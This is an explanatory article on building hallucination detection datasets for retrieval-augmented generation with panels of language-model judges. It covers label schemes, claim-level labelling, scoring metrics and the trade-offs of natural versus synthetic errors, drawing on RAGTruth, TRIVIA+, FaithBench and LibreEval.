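# Building hallucination detection datasets with several language-model judges

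## What a hallucination detection dataset contains and what it is for

A hallucination detection dataset is a collection of language model answers, each paired with the text the model was supposed to rely on and a label for whether that text supports the answer. Developers use these datasets to train and test programs that catch unsupported answers. The need for them comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a very common way of using language models.

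A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training. It has no access to a company's private files or last week's news, and it cannot easily show where an answer came from. A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system first searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's prompt. These passages are called the context, and the model writes its response from the question and context together. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) treats ordinary generation as a function y = f(x), from an input x to an output y, and retrieval as a way of enriching x with outside knowledge. Lewis and Perez (2020) introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* and found that models with retrieval wrote more specific and more factual text than a comparable model without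 it.

Tamber, Bao and colleagues note in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) that models given retrieved text still add details the text lacks, misrepresent it, or contradict it. In this setting, a hallucination is content in a response that the retrieved text contradicts or does not support.

### One record

Arize's *LibreEval* is an open dataset of 74,917 labelled responses. Arize, which runs a platform for evaluating AI applications, released it in spring 2025. Each record has five main fields, and one of Arize's own examples, built on a passage about the database company MongoDB, fills them like this:

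| Field | What it holds | The MongoDB record |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What a user asks the system | Misprinted in Arize's document; the response reads like an answer about expansion plans |
| Context | The retrieved text | MongoDB's managed service, Atlas, is "available in over 115 regions across major cloud providers" and lets customers scale capacity up or down |
| Response | The model's answer | MongoDB plans about 40 new regions by 2025, mostly in Southeast Asia and Africa; it has announced partnerships with Oracle Cloud and IBM Cloud; regulatory problems have slightly delayed the rollouts; it wants 8 to 10 new regions in India and Brazil within 18 months |
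| Label | "Hallucinated" or "factual" | Hallucinated |
| Explanation | A paragraph justifying the label | None printed |

The response is fluent, specific and about the right company, so a reader who saw it alone would have little reason to doubt it. But the context gives a count of existing regions and doesn't mention future regions, new partners or regulators. A useful explanation would identify that gap, so that anyone auditing the dataset could check the label without redoing the work. This case is easy because the context is three sentences long and nearly every clause of the response is unsupported. A single wrong date in an otherwise accurate answer to a forty-page manual is much harder to spot.

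### Faithful and factual

Labeling that record didn't require looking up MongoDB's real plans. Even if the company had been about to open 40 regions, the label would be the same, because the context didn't support the claim. The label concerns faithfulness, which is agreement with the context, rather than factuality, which is agreement with the world. A statement can have either one without the other. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) separated the two in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, a study of machine-written news summaries.

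*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) gives annotators an example of a true statement that counts as unfaithful. A response to a question about *Toy Story 5* calls Pete Docter the Chief Creative Officer of Pixar. He does hold that job, but the source article only reports his views on the film and never gives his title, so the correct label is "not mentioned". A false statement can also be faithful. The title of FaithEval, an earlier benchmark that the paper reviews, includes the phrase "the moon is made of marshmallows". If a retrieved document contains that sentence and the response repeats it, a faithfulness dataset labels the response clean.

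How much this matters depends on the documents. Chen and colleagues argue that when the context is accurate, a faithfulness check also catches factual errors, along with some true statements that lack support. When the search step returns an outdated or mistaken page, the check misses errors copied from it. In 2020, Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of the information that summarizers had added from outside the article was wrong, though models with general pretraining got more of their additions right than models without it. Today's far stronger models probably do better still, which would make unsupported statements less likely to be false than they were then.

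LibreEval's label for answers without hallucinations, "factual", can be confusing because Arize defines it in the judging prompt as correct relative to the reference text, which is faithfulness. Arize's guidance, *When To Use Hallucination Eval Template*, warns that the check is not useful for checking general facts such as Michael Jordan's birthday.

### Detectors, judges and panels

A detector is any program that takes a context, a question and a response and outputs whether the response contains a hallucination. Some detectors are small models trained only for this task, such as Vectara's HHEM-2.1-Open, which has 110 million parameters. Others are general language models prompted to do it.

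A judge is a general language model whose prompt asks it to label a response. A panel is several judges that label the same response, plus a rule for combining their votes. LibreEval, for example, takes the majority vote of three judges. The same model can be used as a judge or a detector. GPT-4o is a judge when it helps to label a dataset, and a detector when someone scores its answers against a dataset's labels.

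A panel of large models that is too expensive to run on live traffic can still label a dataset once, and a small model trained on those labels can then check responses at a lower running cost. At LibreEval's launch, Arize said that customers who checked every response with a top model were roughly doubling their bill for running models. Training one of its small detectors on the LibreEval dataset cost about $30, and the company estimated that such a detector could cut the cost of checking by up to a factor of ten.

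### Scoring a detector

A tester scores a detector by comparing its outputs with the dataset's reference labels, which are the labels treated as correct. Tamber and colleagues publish the raw counts for one detector, FaithJudge. It is a language model whose prompt includes other summaries of the same article, with the errors people marked in them. The reference labels come from human annotators, and the counts below leave out 151 summaries with errors that the annotators considered benign or questionable.

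| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 322 | 74 | 396 |
| Clean | 27 | 176 | 203 |
| Total | 349 | 250 | 599 |

Five measures follow from these four inner cells:

- **Sensitivity**, also called recall, is the share of hallucinated responses that the detector flags: 322 / 396 = 0.813.
- **Specificity** is the share of clean responses that it passes: 176 / 203 = 0.867.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged responses that really are hallucinated: 322 / 349 = 0.923.
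- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity. It simplifies to twice the catches, divided by twice the catches plus all the errors of both kinds: 644 / (644 + 27 + 74) = 0.864.
- **Balanced accuracy** is the plain average of sensitivity and specificity: (0.813 + 0.867) / 2 = 0.840.

F1 does not count the 176 clean responses that the detector correctly passed, so it can be high even for a useless detector. A detector that flagged all 599 summaries would have a sensitivity of 1 and a precision of 396 / 599 = 0.661. Its F1 would be 0.796, not far below FaithJudge's, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as random guessing.

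Precision and F1 also depend on the share of hallucinations in the data, even for the same detector. Suppose FaithJudge kept its sensitivity and specificity on 1,000 responses of which only 100 were hallucinated. It would catch 81 of them and wrongly flag about 120 of the 900 clean ones. Precision would fall to about 0.40 and F1 to about 0.54, while balanced accuracy would stay the same. F1 scores from datasets with different shares of hallucinations are therefore not comparable.

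Papers also differ in which F1 they report. Tamber and colleagues report a "macro" F1 of 0.821 for the counts above. This is the average of the F1 for the hallucinated class (0.864) and the F1 for the clean class (0.777).

### Why test labels have to be better than training labels

All these measures assume the reference labels are correct. Chen and colleagues tested what happens when some labels are wrong, using TRIVIA+, their benchmark of 3,224 responses with human labels. They had a single judge label the same material, and it was right 74.9% of the time. They then replaced the human labels with the judge's, separately for testing and for training.

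Testing against the judge's labels greatly inflated one detector's score. The detector, which was the judge's own prompt with three worked examples added, had an F1 of 0.692 against human labels and 0.929 against the judge's labels. It tended to repeat the judge's mistakes, and the test counted each repeated mistake as a success. Random label errors lower the score instead. When the researchers flipped 15% of the human labels at random, the measured F1 of the plain judge fell from 0.694 to 0.609.

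In training, the judge's labels did much less harm. Scored against human labels, a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model reached an F1 of 0.643 after training on the judge's labels and 0.663 after training on human labels. No single wrong label determines what a model learns from a large training set, but every wrong test label directly affects the score. This result comes from one model on one benchmark, and the model's F1 was only 0.663 even with human labels, so the loss may be larger for stronger detectors. Still, the difference between the effects on training and testing is large enough to support Chen and colleagues' proposal that people verify the test labels and tolerate some noise in the training labels. LibreEval uses its panel's labels for both.

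### From human annotators to model judges

Human labels are expensive. TRIVIA+ needed 18 trained annotators and up to six labels per response. Its contexts average 9,300 characters, and the longest has 94,000. Length is a bigger problem here than in most annotation work because an annotator can confirm that a claim is supported by finding one passage, but has to read the whole context to establish that nothing supports it, and even trained annotators miss things. Few dataset builders can afford to label tens of thousands of responses this way.

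Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made model judges respectable with *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They gave GPT-4 pairs of chatbot replies and asked which was better. GPT-4's choices matched human preferences in over 80% of cases, about as often as people agreed with each other. Arize's account of LibreEval cites this finding, as do many other papers on model judges.

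The 80% agreement with people comes from a model several generations old and was measured on preferences between two chat replies, not on hallucinations. Such preferences are partly a matter of taste, so disagreement among people limits how high agreement can go. Whether a context mentions Docter's job title usually has a right answer, so a builder can learn little from the 80% figure about how well a model would label hallucinations. Another result in the same study is closer to the labelling task. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten math problems with candidate answers, each twice with the order of the answers swapped, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 trials. With a reference solution in the prompt, it failed in 3 of 20. This is mildly encouraging for hallucination labelling, where the judge always has a reference text, but twenty trials are very few.

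Later studies have mostly recommended caution. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) describes a 2024 study by Bavaresco and colleagues that tested model judges on 20 datasets. The judges' agreement with people varied widely by model and type of data, and the researchers advised checking judges against human annotators for each new use. The 74.9% result on TRIVIA+ also supports caution.

Most builders now have to use a panel of judges at this scale, and they work in a fairly fixed order. They first define a hallucination and decide whether to label whole responses or smaller pieces. Then they collect contexts and have models produce responses, enough of them with errors. The panel votes on each response, and people check a sample of the panel's labels. Benchmarking detectors makes sense only after that check. Mistakes in early steps affect the later ones. If the definition is vague, the judges will disagree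 about how to apply it, and the human checkers will have no firm standard for deciding which judge was right.

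## Deciding what counts as an error and how finely to label it

Defining a hallucination as "content that the context contradicts or does not support" is fair, but it leaves many real cases open. For example, a response might say "Joe Biden" where the article says "President Biden", describe a train that was 2 hours 45 minutes late as almost 3 hours late, or list only two of the four conditions for a refund. Judges given only this definition may well disagree on all of these cases. A dataset builder settles them by choosing a set of labels and writing rules for applying them. RAGTruth, TRIVIA+, FaithBench and LibreEval use different labels and rules.

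### What the labels distinguish

Several schemes separate contradiction from lack of support. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of nearly 18,000 responses by six models, calls these conflict and baseless information. If a restaurant's record shows that it takes no reservations and the response offers them, that is a conflict. If the record lists takeout and the response offers takeout and delivery, the delivery is baseless. TRIVIA+, by Chen and colleagues, labels the same errors Contradicted and Not Mentioned, and has two labels for clean sentences, Supported and Supplementary. Supplementary here means filler, not extra facts. The annotators' guide gives the example "The answer is based on my understanding of the article." A judge that took the word in its ordinary sense would label unsupported facts as clean, and the benchmark would miss errors it is meant to collect.

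Labeling contradictions separately from unsupported claims helps when someone audits the labels. A builder can require the judge to quote the passage that a claim contradicts and then check the quotation, but an unsupported claim has no such passage to quote.

Niu and colleagues also grade how obvious each error is, which gives them four labels: evident conflict, subtle conflict, evident baseless information and subtle baseless information. A subtle conflict shifts the meaning of the source, as when a law against "disparaging" trademarks becomes a law against "disqualified" ones. Writing "cooked onions" where the recipe has only "onions" is subtle baseless information. They give the same label to a daily happy hour from 4 to 7 pm, which a model made up from a review praising an "amazing happy hour". They class an invented delivery service as evident, and it is hard to see why invented hours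 are subtler. Judges who use this scale will probably disagree about which errors are subtle.

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of machine-written summaries, grades errors by whether a reader would mind them. A Benign hallucination is supported by common sense or world knowledge, so a reader accepts or even welcomes it. An Unwanted one is a clear hallucination that isn't benign. Questionable covers cases where the answer depends on whom you ask. These labels are closer to what a product team cares about, but the annotators found them harder to apply. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.748 when only clean and Unwanted summaries counted, and 0.58 with Questionable as a third category and Benign merged into clean.

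Some of the published examples have different labels even though most readers would find the additions about equally harmless. A summary that calls *Finding Dory* a film, when the passage never uses the word, is labeled Benign. Another passage gives 77,984 "cases" confirmed in China and more than two dozen other countries by February 2020, and a summary that calls them cases "of the disease" is labeled Unwanted.

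LibreEval's basic label is "hallucinated" or "factual", and Arize also sorts the errors into six types. Entity errors are wrong names, dates, places or objects, and relation errors are wrong quantities, times or causes connecting them. Overclaims are exaggerations. Outdated information is presented as current, while unverifiable information sounds plausible but can't be confirmed by any common source. Incomplete responses leave out critical details.

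The types overlap. A wrong date could be an entity error or a wrong relation in time, and when Arize prompted models to produce relation errors, the judges classed 31% of the responses as entity errors. Two of the types also bring factuality back into a dataset about faithfulness, because judges need knowledge from outside the context to apply them. They have to know what is current to spot outdated information, and what common sources contain to call something unverifiable.

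### True statements missing from the context

Biden's first name is a good test of a label set because the statement is clearly true. Only FaithBench includes this example. The other rows show how it would be labeled under each dataset's own rules.

| Dataset | Labels | "Joe Biden" where the source has only "President Biden" |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Evident or subtle conflict, evident or subtle baseless information | Baseless, with a tag for statements that may be true |
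| TRIVIA+ | Supported, Contradicted, Not Mentioned, Supplementary | Not Mentioned |
| FaithBench | Unwanted, Benign, Questionable (or no error) | Benign |
| LibreEval | Hallucinated or factual, plus six types | Hallucinated, though none of the six types fits well |

Niu and colleagues count facts that a model adds as errors, even if they might be true, for two reasons. Models make many mistakes when they supply detailed facts, partly because their knowledge goes out of date, and developers usually tell RAG systems not to add facts of their own. Niu and colleagues still tagged the spans that might be true, which make up 1,928 of RAGTruth's 14,289 error spans (13%) and 29% of the error spans in question answering.

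Whether such cases count can change which model looks best. When Bao and colleagues counted only Unwanted errors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had hallucinated in 49% of its summaries, the fourth-lowest rate of ten models. When they counted Questionable and Benign errors too, the figure rose to 84% and the model tied for seventh. (All the rates are high because FaithBench concentrates on cases that divided existing detectors.)

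Much narrower conventions can also change the error count. Some of RAGTruth's responses describe a business from a data record with empty fields, and models often read an empty field as "no". Niu and colleagues count this as baseless, and it accounts for 209 of GPT-4's 354 error spans on that task. Dropping the convention would more than halve GPT-4's error count there.

RAGTruth's solution seems the best of the four. It labels the statement unsupported and adds a tag, so anyone who wants a more lenient dataset can filter out the tagged cases. Nobody could recover the strict labels from the lenient ones alone. But the tag will be less reliable than the label, because assigning it requires a judgment about the world.

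### Whether an omission is a hallucination

LibreEval's incompleteness type conflicts with its own definition of a hallucination. Arize defines a hallucination as information in the response that is not in the question or context, and a missing detail is not information in the response. The instructions to human labellers don't mention completeness either. A judge that follows the definition should therefore pass an incomplete response, but one that considers whether the response is useful might fail it.

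The votes suggest that the judges had no rule for incompleteness. All three agreed on only 35.8% of synthetic incompleteness errors (those that a model made on request) and 47.8% of natural ones, compared with 87.7% and 45.5% for entity errors. Arize reports conflicting figures for some other error types. For example, it gives the rate of unanimity on synthetic overclaims as 75.8% in one passage and 61.2% in another. The figure for synthetic incompleteness is the same in both passages.

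Incompleteness is also too common to ignore. The judges labeled 5.96% of English responses to an ordinary prompt as incomplete, nearly half of all those they judged hallucinated. Yet when Arize told models to leave out critical details, the judges called 90.83% of the responses factual, slightly more than the 87.53% for ordinary prompts. Arize suggests that models resist writing incomplete answers. It seems at least as likely that the models did leave details out, and that the judges called the responses factual because they were checking for made-up information and found none.

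Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found that judges are worse at detecting missing facts than added or altered ones. They built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each a correct note and a copy with one error, and had judges score the notes against the transcript of the consultation. When the error was something added or altered, the judges scored the flawed note below the correct one 79% to 94% of the time, depending on how the researchers set up the judge. When a fact was missing, they did so 50% to 63% of the time, where 50% is chance. Rewording the prompt and taking votes did not fix this, so a panel of judges may not fix it either.

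It helped to make the judge list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. The more sensitive of two versions of this method still caught only 37% of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6% of complete notes. The method also needs a standard for which facts matter. Two frontier models that graded the importance of the same details barely agreed beyond chance, with a kappa of 0.18 (another agreement score on which 0 is chance). A different pair of models reached 0.66 with a written rubric.

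An omission is usually a different error from unsupported content, and a judge checks for it differently. The judge checks faithfulness by looking in the context for each thing the response states, and completeness by looking in the response for each thing the question calls for. Researchers who study mental health chatbots already separate the two errors. The judge prompt in *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) defines each one separately and describes an omission as a failure to include something the user asked for. *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) reports omissions at 13.2% and hallucinations at 6.5%, a difference that a single combined label would hide.

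An omission counts as a hallucination only when the response presents a partial list as complete. If the context gives four conditions for a refund, including a receipt, "you need a receipt" is supported but incomplete, while "you only need a receipt" contradicts the context. Other omissions belong under a separate label or outside the dataset.

### Responses, sentences, spans and claims

A builder also has to decide how much text each label covers. One label per response is the cheapest and the easiest to agree on. Niu and colleagues' two annotators agreed on 91.8% of responses, but on 78.8% at the span level. A response label is enough to block a bad answer, but it doesn't show which part to repair, and an auditor who doubts the label has to recheck the whole response.

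Labeling each sentence, as in TRIVIA+, narrows down where an error is, but a sentence can contain several facts. One example from Chen and colleagues is a sentence stating that a battle took place near Gettysburg, Pennsylvania, and caused over 50,000 casualties. The context supports the location but gives no casualty figure, so the whole sentence is labeled Not Mentioned.

A span label would mark only the casualty figure. Huang and Lane (2026) point out in *SHAM-Bench* that this lets an editor remove the unsupported words and keep the rest, and that it gives a finer training signal. However, span labels cost more. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025) puts the cost of human span labels for RAGTruth's question-answering portion at roughly $3,000, compared with $535 for having GPT-4o label the spans in its own dataset. The two costs are only loosely comparable because the datasets cover different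 material.

The harder problem with spans is deciding where they begin and end. For the same error, one annotator may mark a noun, another the phrase around it and another the whole sentence. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, found a Chinese dataset where a label covered only two of the three characters in the word for "producer". They instead had people correct the answers in a word processor that recorded what they deleted. Annotators found more errors this way than by labelling spans, and agreed with each other more. Each annotator took about four minutes per answer, at a cost of about $0.37. They used Google or GPT-4o to check facts. Correcting a response against a fixed context should be easier, but the researchers did not test that.

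Fine labels can always be converted into coarser ones. Huang and Lane turn span labels into sentence labels by counting a sentence as hallucinated if any marked span overlaps it. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) labels whole responses in RAGTruth's question-answering portion, counting a response as hallucinated if it contains a marked span of any type, which gives 1,706 hallucinated responses out of 5,767. The coarser labels no longer record the type or severity of the errors.

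Coarse labels cannot be accurately converted into finer ones. The experiments in *CORTEX* (2026) needed a label for every token (a word or piece of a word), but one of the two datasets had labels only for sentences. *CORTEX* therefore marked every token in a bad sentence as hallucinated. In the Gettysburg sentence, this would label the correct location as an error too. A builder who has the resources should label at the finest level on which judges still agree.

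The level to label at may well be the claim, a single statement that a judge can check on its own. Claims are about as fine as spans, but judges don't have to agree on where an error begins and ends. Labeling claims does require splitting the response first, and a bad split can change its meaning.

### A response with five claims

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show the procedure in *RT4CHART*, a detector that works claim by claim, using a made-up customer service question about free-trial rules. The context has four sentences: the promotional extension is for the free-trial plan only; only new users are eligible, and they must verify their identity before activation; the trial lasts 14 days; and eligible users may request one seven-day extension.

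A model splits the single-sentence response into five claims. The model receives only the response, so the context cannot influence the wording of the claims. It has to keep every negation, quantity, date, and "may" or "must".

| Claim | Evidence in the context | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The policy applies to all users | Only new users are eligible | Contradicted |
| Verification is not required | Users must verify their identity | Contradicted |
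| The trial lasts 14 days | The same statement | Entailed |
| Verified new users can get one 7-day extension | The sentences on the plan, on eligibility and on the extension | Entailed |
| The trial includes priority email support | None | Baseless |

A judge then compares each claim with short, overlapping chunks of the context, here two sentences at a time. It provisionally labels a claim Contradicted if any chunk contradicts it, Entailed if no chunk contradicts it and at least one supports it, and Baseless otherwise. This works for the claim about the length of the trial but not for the one about the extension, because the evidence for the extension is spread over the first, second and fourth sentences and no chunk contains all three. The judge therefore checks every claim again against the full context, and the extension claim changes from Baseless to Entailed. The claim about email support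 stays Baseless because the context doesn't mention it.

Anyone who splits long documents into pieces before judging will run into the extension problem. Skipping the second pass would produce false alarms on the responses that combine sources most heavily.

Even this simple example has a doubtful label. "Only new users are eligible" could refer to the trial or just to the extension. If it refers to the extension, the context doesn't limit who can get the trial, and the claim about all users is Baseless instead of Contradicted. The response is hallucinated either way. Finer labels give judges more to disagree about, and some of those disagreements don't affect whether a response counts as hallucinated.

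The whole procedure cost Yu and colleagues about one cent per response with GPT-4o mini as the judge. At that price, one judge could label the claims in a dataset the size of LibreEval for around $780.

### From claims to a label for the response

Most builders label a whole response hallucinated if any part of it is. Yu and colleagues apply this rule to claims, and Chen and colleagues apply it to sentences, so a three-sentence answer about Gettysburg is labeled hallucinated because of the unsupported casualty figure, even though the rest is fine. The rule makes sense if a single invented fact is enough to mislead a user, but it also compounds the judge's mistakes, because wrongly flagging one claim is enough to mislabel an accurate response.

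Suppose a judge wrongly flags a supported claim with probability q, and its mistakes are independent. It passes a clean response with n claims only if it passes every claim, which has probability (1 − q)^n. So it wrongly flags the response with probability

1 − (1 − q)^n

If a judge wrongly flags 2% of supported claims and its mistakes are independent, it will flag about 10% of clean responses with five claims, 18% with ten, and 33% with twenty. To keep the rate at 2% for ten-claim responses, it could wrongly flag only about 0.2% of supported claims. In practice, mistakes on the same response tend to occur together, because a judge that misreads a passage may get every claim based on it wrong. The true rates for whole responses are therefore lower than these, though never lower than the 2% for a single claim.

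The same arithmetic makes bad responses easier to detect when they contain several bad claims. Again assuming its mistakes are independent, a judge that catches 70% of bad claims will catch about 97% of responses that contain three of them, compared with 70% of responses that contain only one.

Both effects push long responses towards the "hallucinated" label. This is partly justified, since Niu and colleagues found more errors in longer responses. The rest comes from the labelling rule, and a detector trained on such labels may partly learn to flag responses for being long. Another judge could recheck each flagged claim. If it also had a 2% false alarm rate and its mistakes were unrelated to the first judge's, the share of clean ten-claim responses wrongly labelled would fall from 18% to 0.4%. Real judges share some of their mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. Builders should also publish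 the claim or sentence labels, as Chen and colleagues planned to do, so that others can try a different rule.

### An instruction for the hard cases

Refusals need a labeling rule because many RAG prompts include instructions to refuse in some cases. Niu and colleagues told models to reply "Unable to answer based on given passages" when the passages lacked the answer. That reply is a claim about the passages, and it is false if they contain the answer. Chen and colleagues have annotators record separately whether the question was answerable and whether the response declined to answer, so correct refusals can be distinguished from needless ones.

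Their guide also allows inference by paraphrase, arithmetic or reasoning from the article. For example, if the article says a company will "pick, pack, ship" products, a response can say that the company handles fulfilment logistics. This allowance could make judges too lenient. When Yu and colleagues re-annotated part of RAGTruth, 621 of the 3,540 error spans they added were inferences stated as fact, such as a tentative legal analysis that the response presented as settled.

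For common knowledge, Chen and colleagues let annotators look up general terms and concepts but not particular events, dates or people. This is the clearest boundary in any of the four datasets. When documents conflict, their rule is to weigh the source, its date and its authority, which leaves a lot to each judge's discretion. Bao and colleagues removed passages that contradicted themselves, but a builder who wants realistic search results can't remove every conflict. Dates are the easiest part of the rule to apply consistently, and a tag can mark the conflicts that dates don't resolve.

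An instruction for a panel could then read:

> Label each claim in the response using only the question and the context. Choose Supported if the context states the claim, or if the claim follows by paraphrase, arithmetic or reasoning that no careful reader would dispute. Choose Contradicted if the claim and the context cannot both be true. Quote your evidence for either label. Otherwise choose Not in Context. Skip text that makes no claim. A claim that is more certain or more general than its source is not Supported. You may rely on the meaning of words and general concepts, but not on outside knowledge of particular people, organisations, events, dates or figures. If you believe a Not in Context claim is true, keep that label and add the tag "possibly true". Treat "the documents do not say" as a claim about the context, which is Supported if the answer is missing and Contradicted if the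 answer is there. "I don't know" makes no claim. Tag both as refusals. If documents disagree and their dates show that one replaces another, follow the newer one. Otherwise, a claim that reports the disagreement is Supported, and a claim that takes one side should be tagged "conflicting context" and left unlabelled. Do not mark a response down for leaving something out, unless it presents a partial answer as complete. The response is hallucinated if any claim is Contradicted or Not in Context. Otherwise, if any claim is tagged "conflicting context", send the response to a person.

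## Collecting contexts and producing responses with natural or synthetic errors

The responses that judges label must include enough errors. Builders can get natural errors by collecting ordinary responses, or synthetic errors by having a model make them on purpose. LibreEval contains both. Arize published the code and prompts used to build it, so others can inspect or reuse every stage.

### From a website to a question

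The LibreEval program starts from a configuration file that specifies a website, a language, the desired types of questions and errors, and the models to use. It downloads pages from the site, and a language model picks the one or two most interesting paragraphs on each page to serve as contexts. Arize collected its pages between November 2024 and January 2025, partly hoping to find text that models had not yet trained on. The English contexts come from ten sites, including MedlinePlus, NASA's Earth Observatory, Cornell's legal reference pages, Investopedia, and the documentation for MongoDB and Databricks. Health and science make up just over half of these contexts.

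A model then reads one paragraph and writes a question about it. In a real RAG system the question comes first, and the search may return irrelevant passages or miss the one with the answer. LibreEval has no search step, so the answering model usually gets the right paragraph and little else. Most contexts are under 500 tokens. This easy setting probably makes natural errors rarer than they would be in a deployed system. RAGTruth is closer to real use. Niu and colleagues took web search questions from the MS MARCO dataset, though they kept only everyday topics and three retrieved passages per question to reduce the annotators' work.

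A plain prompt produced 55.5% of LibreEval's English questions, and five prompts designed to provoke mistakes produced about 9% each. These five call for questions that require advanced reasoning, ask for out-of-scope information (such as future events), ask for images or sound, contain errors or contradictions, or have other features that commonly lead to hallucination. All five also require that the paragraph can answer the question, which several of them make impossible because a paragraph can't supply a picture or report the future. When the model writes one of these unanswerable questions, the right response is a refusal. Arize found that every model hallucinated most on the reasoning questions and least on the plain ones.

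### An ordinary prompt or a request for an error

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B wrote both the questions and the responses. For natural responses, the prompt told them to make a sincere effort to answer from the context. For synthetic ones, a script picked at random from six prompts, one for each of LibreEval's error types. The entity-error prompt, for example, tells the model to insert errors "in a way that blends with the context". None of the six prompts includes a correct answer, so the model has to work out the answer and add the error in the same step.

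The panel labelled the English responses as follows:

| Prompt | Judged clean | Judged hallucinated | Total | Share hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20,181 | 1,984 | 22,165 | 9% |
| Requesting an error | 15,079 | 15,600 | 30,679 | 51% |

If about 9% of ordinary responses contain an error, a builder needs about 11,200 of them to get 1,000 natural errors. About 2,000 responses are enough if the prompts request an error.

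The 9% figure is uncertain. A second count in Arize's appendix lists 1,831 errors in 14,684 natural English responses, or 12.5%, which would lower the requirement to about 8,000 responses. If those responses are a subset of the ones behind the 9% figure, the other 7,481 contained only 153 errors, or 2%. In that case the error rate varied widely between batches of material, and a builder should run a small pilot before budgeting.

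Builders who prefer synthetic errors usually point to this low yield. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of injected errors, argues that natural errors are infrequent and unpredictable, vary between models and cost a lot to annotate. The cost is a serious problem when people do the labelling. At the $25 an hour that Niu and colleagues paid annotators, two people spending three minutes each on 11,200 responses would cost $28,000. A panel of three small judges could label the same responses for around $340, at Yu and colleagues' cost of about one cent per response per judge. So cost seems a weak reason for a panel-labelled dataset to rely mostly on synthetic errors.

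The rarity of natural errors harms label quality more, because it lowers the panel's precision. If the panel wrongly flagged 3% of clean responses, for example, roughly 600 of its 1,984 flags on LibreEval's natural English responses would be false alarms, compared with fewer than 500 of its 15,600 flags on the synthetic ones. But rare errors also leave fewer flags to recheck, and people can feasibly review about 2,000 responses.

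### What the models did with the requests

Models often fail to deliver the error a prompt requests, or judges fail to see it. The panel judged 49% of LibreEval's synthetic English responses clean, and the share depended heavily on which error the prompt requested:

| Error requested | Judged clean |
|---|---|
| Incompleteness | 90.83% |
| Outdated information | 48.62% |
| Overclaim | 46.42% |
| Unverifiable information | 27.76% |
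| None (ordinary prompt) | 87.53% |

Arize's report is inconsistent about the last figure. The discussion gives 87.53% as the share of clean responses when incompleteness was requested, but the appendix gives 90.83% for those responses and 87.53% for responses with no requested error. The appendix is almost certainly right, because it counts 12,853 clean responses among the 14,684 English responses with no requested error, which is 87.53%.

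The wording of the incompleteness prompt may have caused some of its failures. It instructs the model to omit critical details "when listing or aggregating information", but a one-fact answer has no list to shorten.

When a response did contain an error, it was often not the type requested. When prompts asked for unverifiable information, the judges put only 18.06% of the responses in that category. They classed 12.94% as entity errors and 7.01% as relation errors, which leaves about a third for the remaining types. According to Arize, requests for entity and relation errors were more reliable, though the two were often confused with each other.

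Arize had aimed for an even split between the six types. Across all languages, it got this instead:

| Error type found by the judges | Share of hallucinated responses |
|---|---|
| Relation error | 30.9% |
| Incompleteness | 23.6% |
| Overclaim | 17.6% |
| Outdated information | 11.1% |
| Unverifiable information | 10.1% |
| Entity error | 6.7% |

The reported share of entity errors looks too low. If the script spread its requests evenly, the prompts for relation errors and unverifiable information alone would have produced roughly 1,600 entity errors in the appendix's English count. Even the highest share Arize gives for entity errors, 8.1%, comes to fewer than 1,200 in the same count. Either the requests were uneven or some labels were mixed up. Anyone who needs a particular error type should count it in the data.

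Overclaims, outdated information and unverifiable information make up nearly 39% of the hallucinations, yet Arize found almost none of them in responses to the ordinary prompt. Arize considers this good coverage of errors that natural data lacks. A critic could equally say that a detector trained on LibreEval learns from many errors that models rarely make unless prompted to, which matters if synthetic errors differ from natural ones.

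LibreEval keeps the synthetic responses that the panel passed, and they make up 43% of its clean English examples. Many probably are clean, because developers train models not to hallucinate. Others must contain errors that the judges missed, and requests for incomplete answers are the most likely source. Dropping every synthetic response that the panel passed would leave only hallucinated synthetic responses, while nearly all the natural ones would be clean. A detector could then do well by recognising the style of a response without checking it against the context.

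That shortcut already exists to some extent, since Arize notes that the synthetic responses tend to be longer. A detector that flagged every synthetic English response and no natural ones would have an F1 of 0.65 and a balanced accuracy of 0.73 without checking any claims. No real detector would separate the two groups perfectly, but these scores are high for a detector that only tells synthetic responses from natural ones. It seems better to keep the synthetic responses that passed and have people check them, at least in the test set.

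### Starting from a correct answer

Other builders give the model a correct answer to alter, so that it doesn't have to find one first. In *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a question, some background text and the right answer, and told it to write a plausible wrong one. In one example, the question is which U.S. highway gives access to Zilpo Road in Kentucky, the right answer is Highway 60, and the hallucinated answer is Highway 70. The prompt describes four kinds of error: contradicting the text, misreading the question, answering at the wrong level of detail, and drawing a false inference. It also limits the wrong answer to about five words more than the right one, so that length is less of a clue to which answer is wrong.

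Li and colleagues used ChatGPT to produce 30,000 wrong outputs, 10,000 each for question answering, dialogue and summarisation. ChatGPT wrote two wrong answers to each question, one after reading the whole instruction at once and one after receiving it piece by piece in a conversation. It was then given worked examples of choosing a right answer over a wrong one, so it picked whichever of its two wrong answers looked more like a right one.

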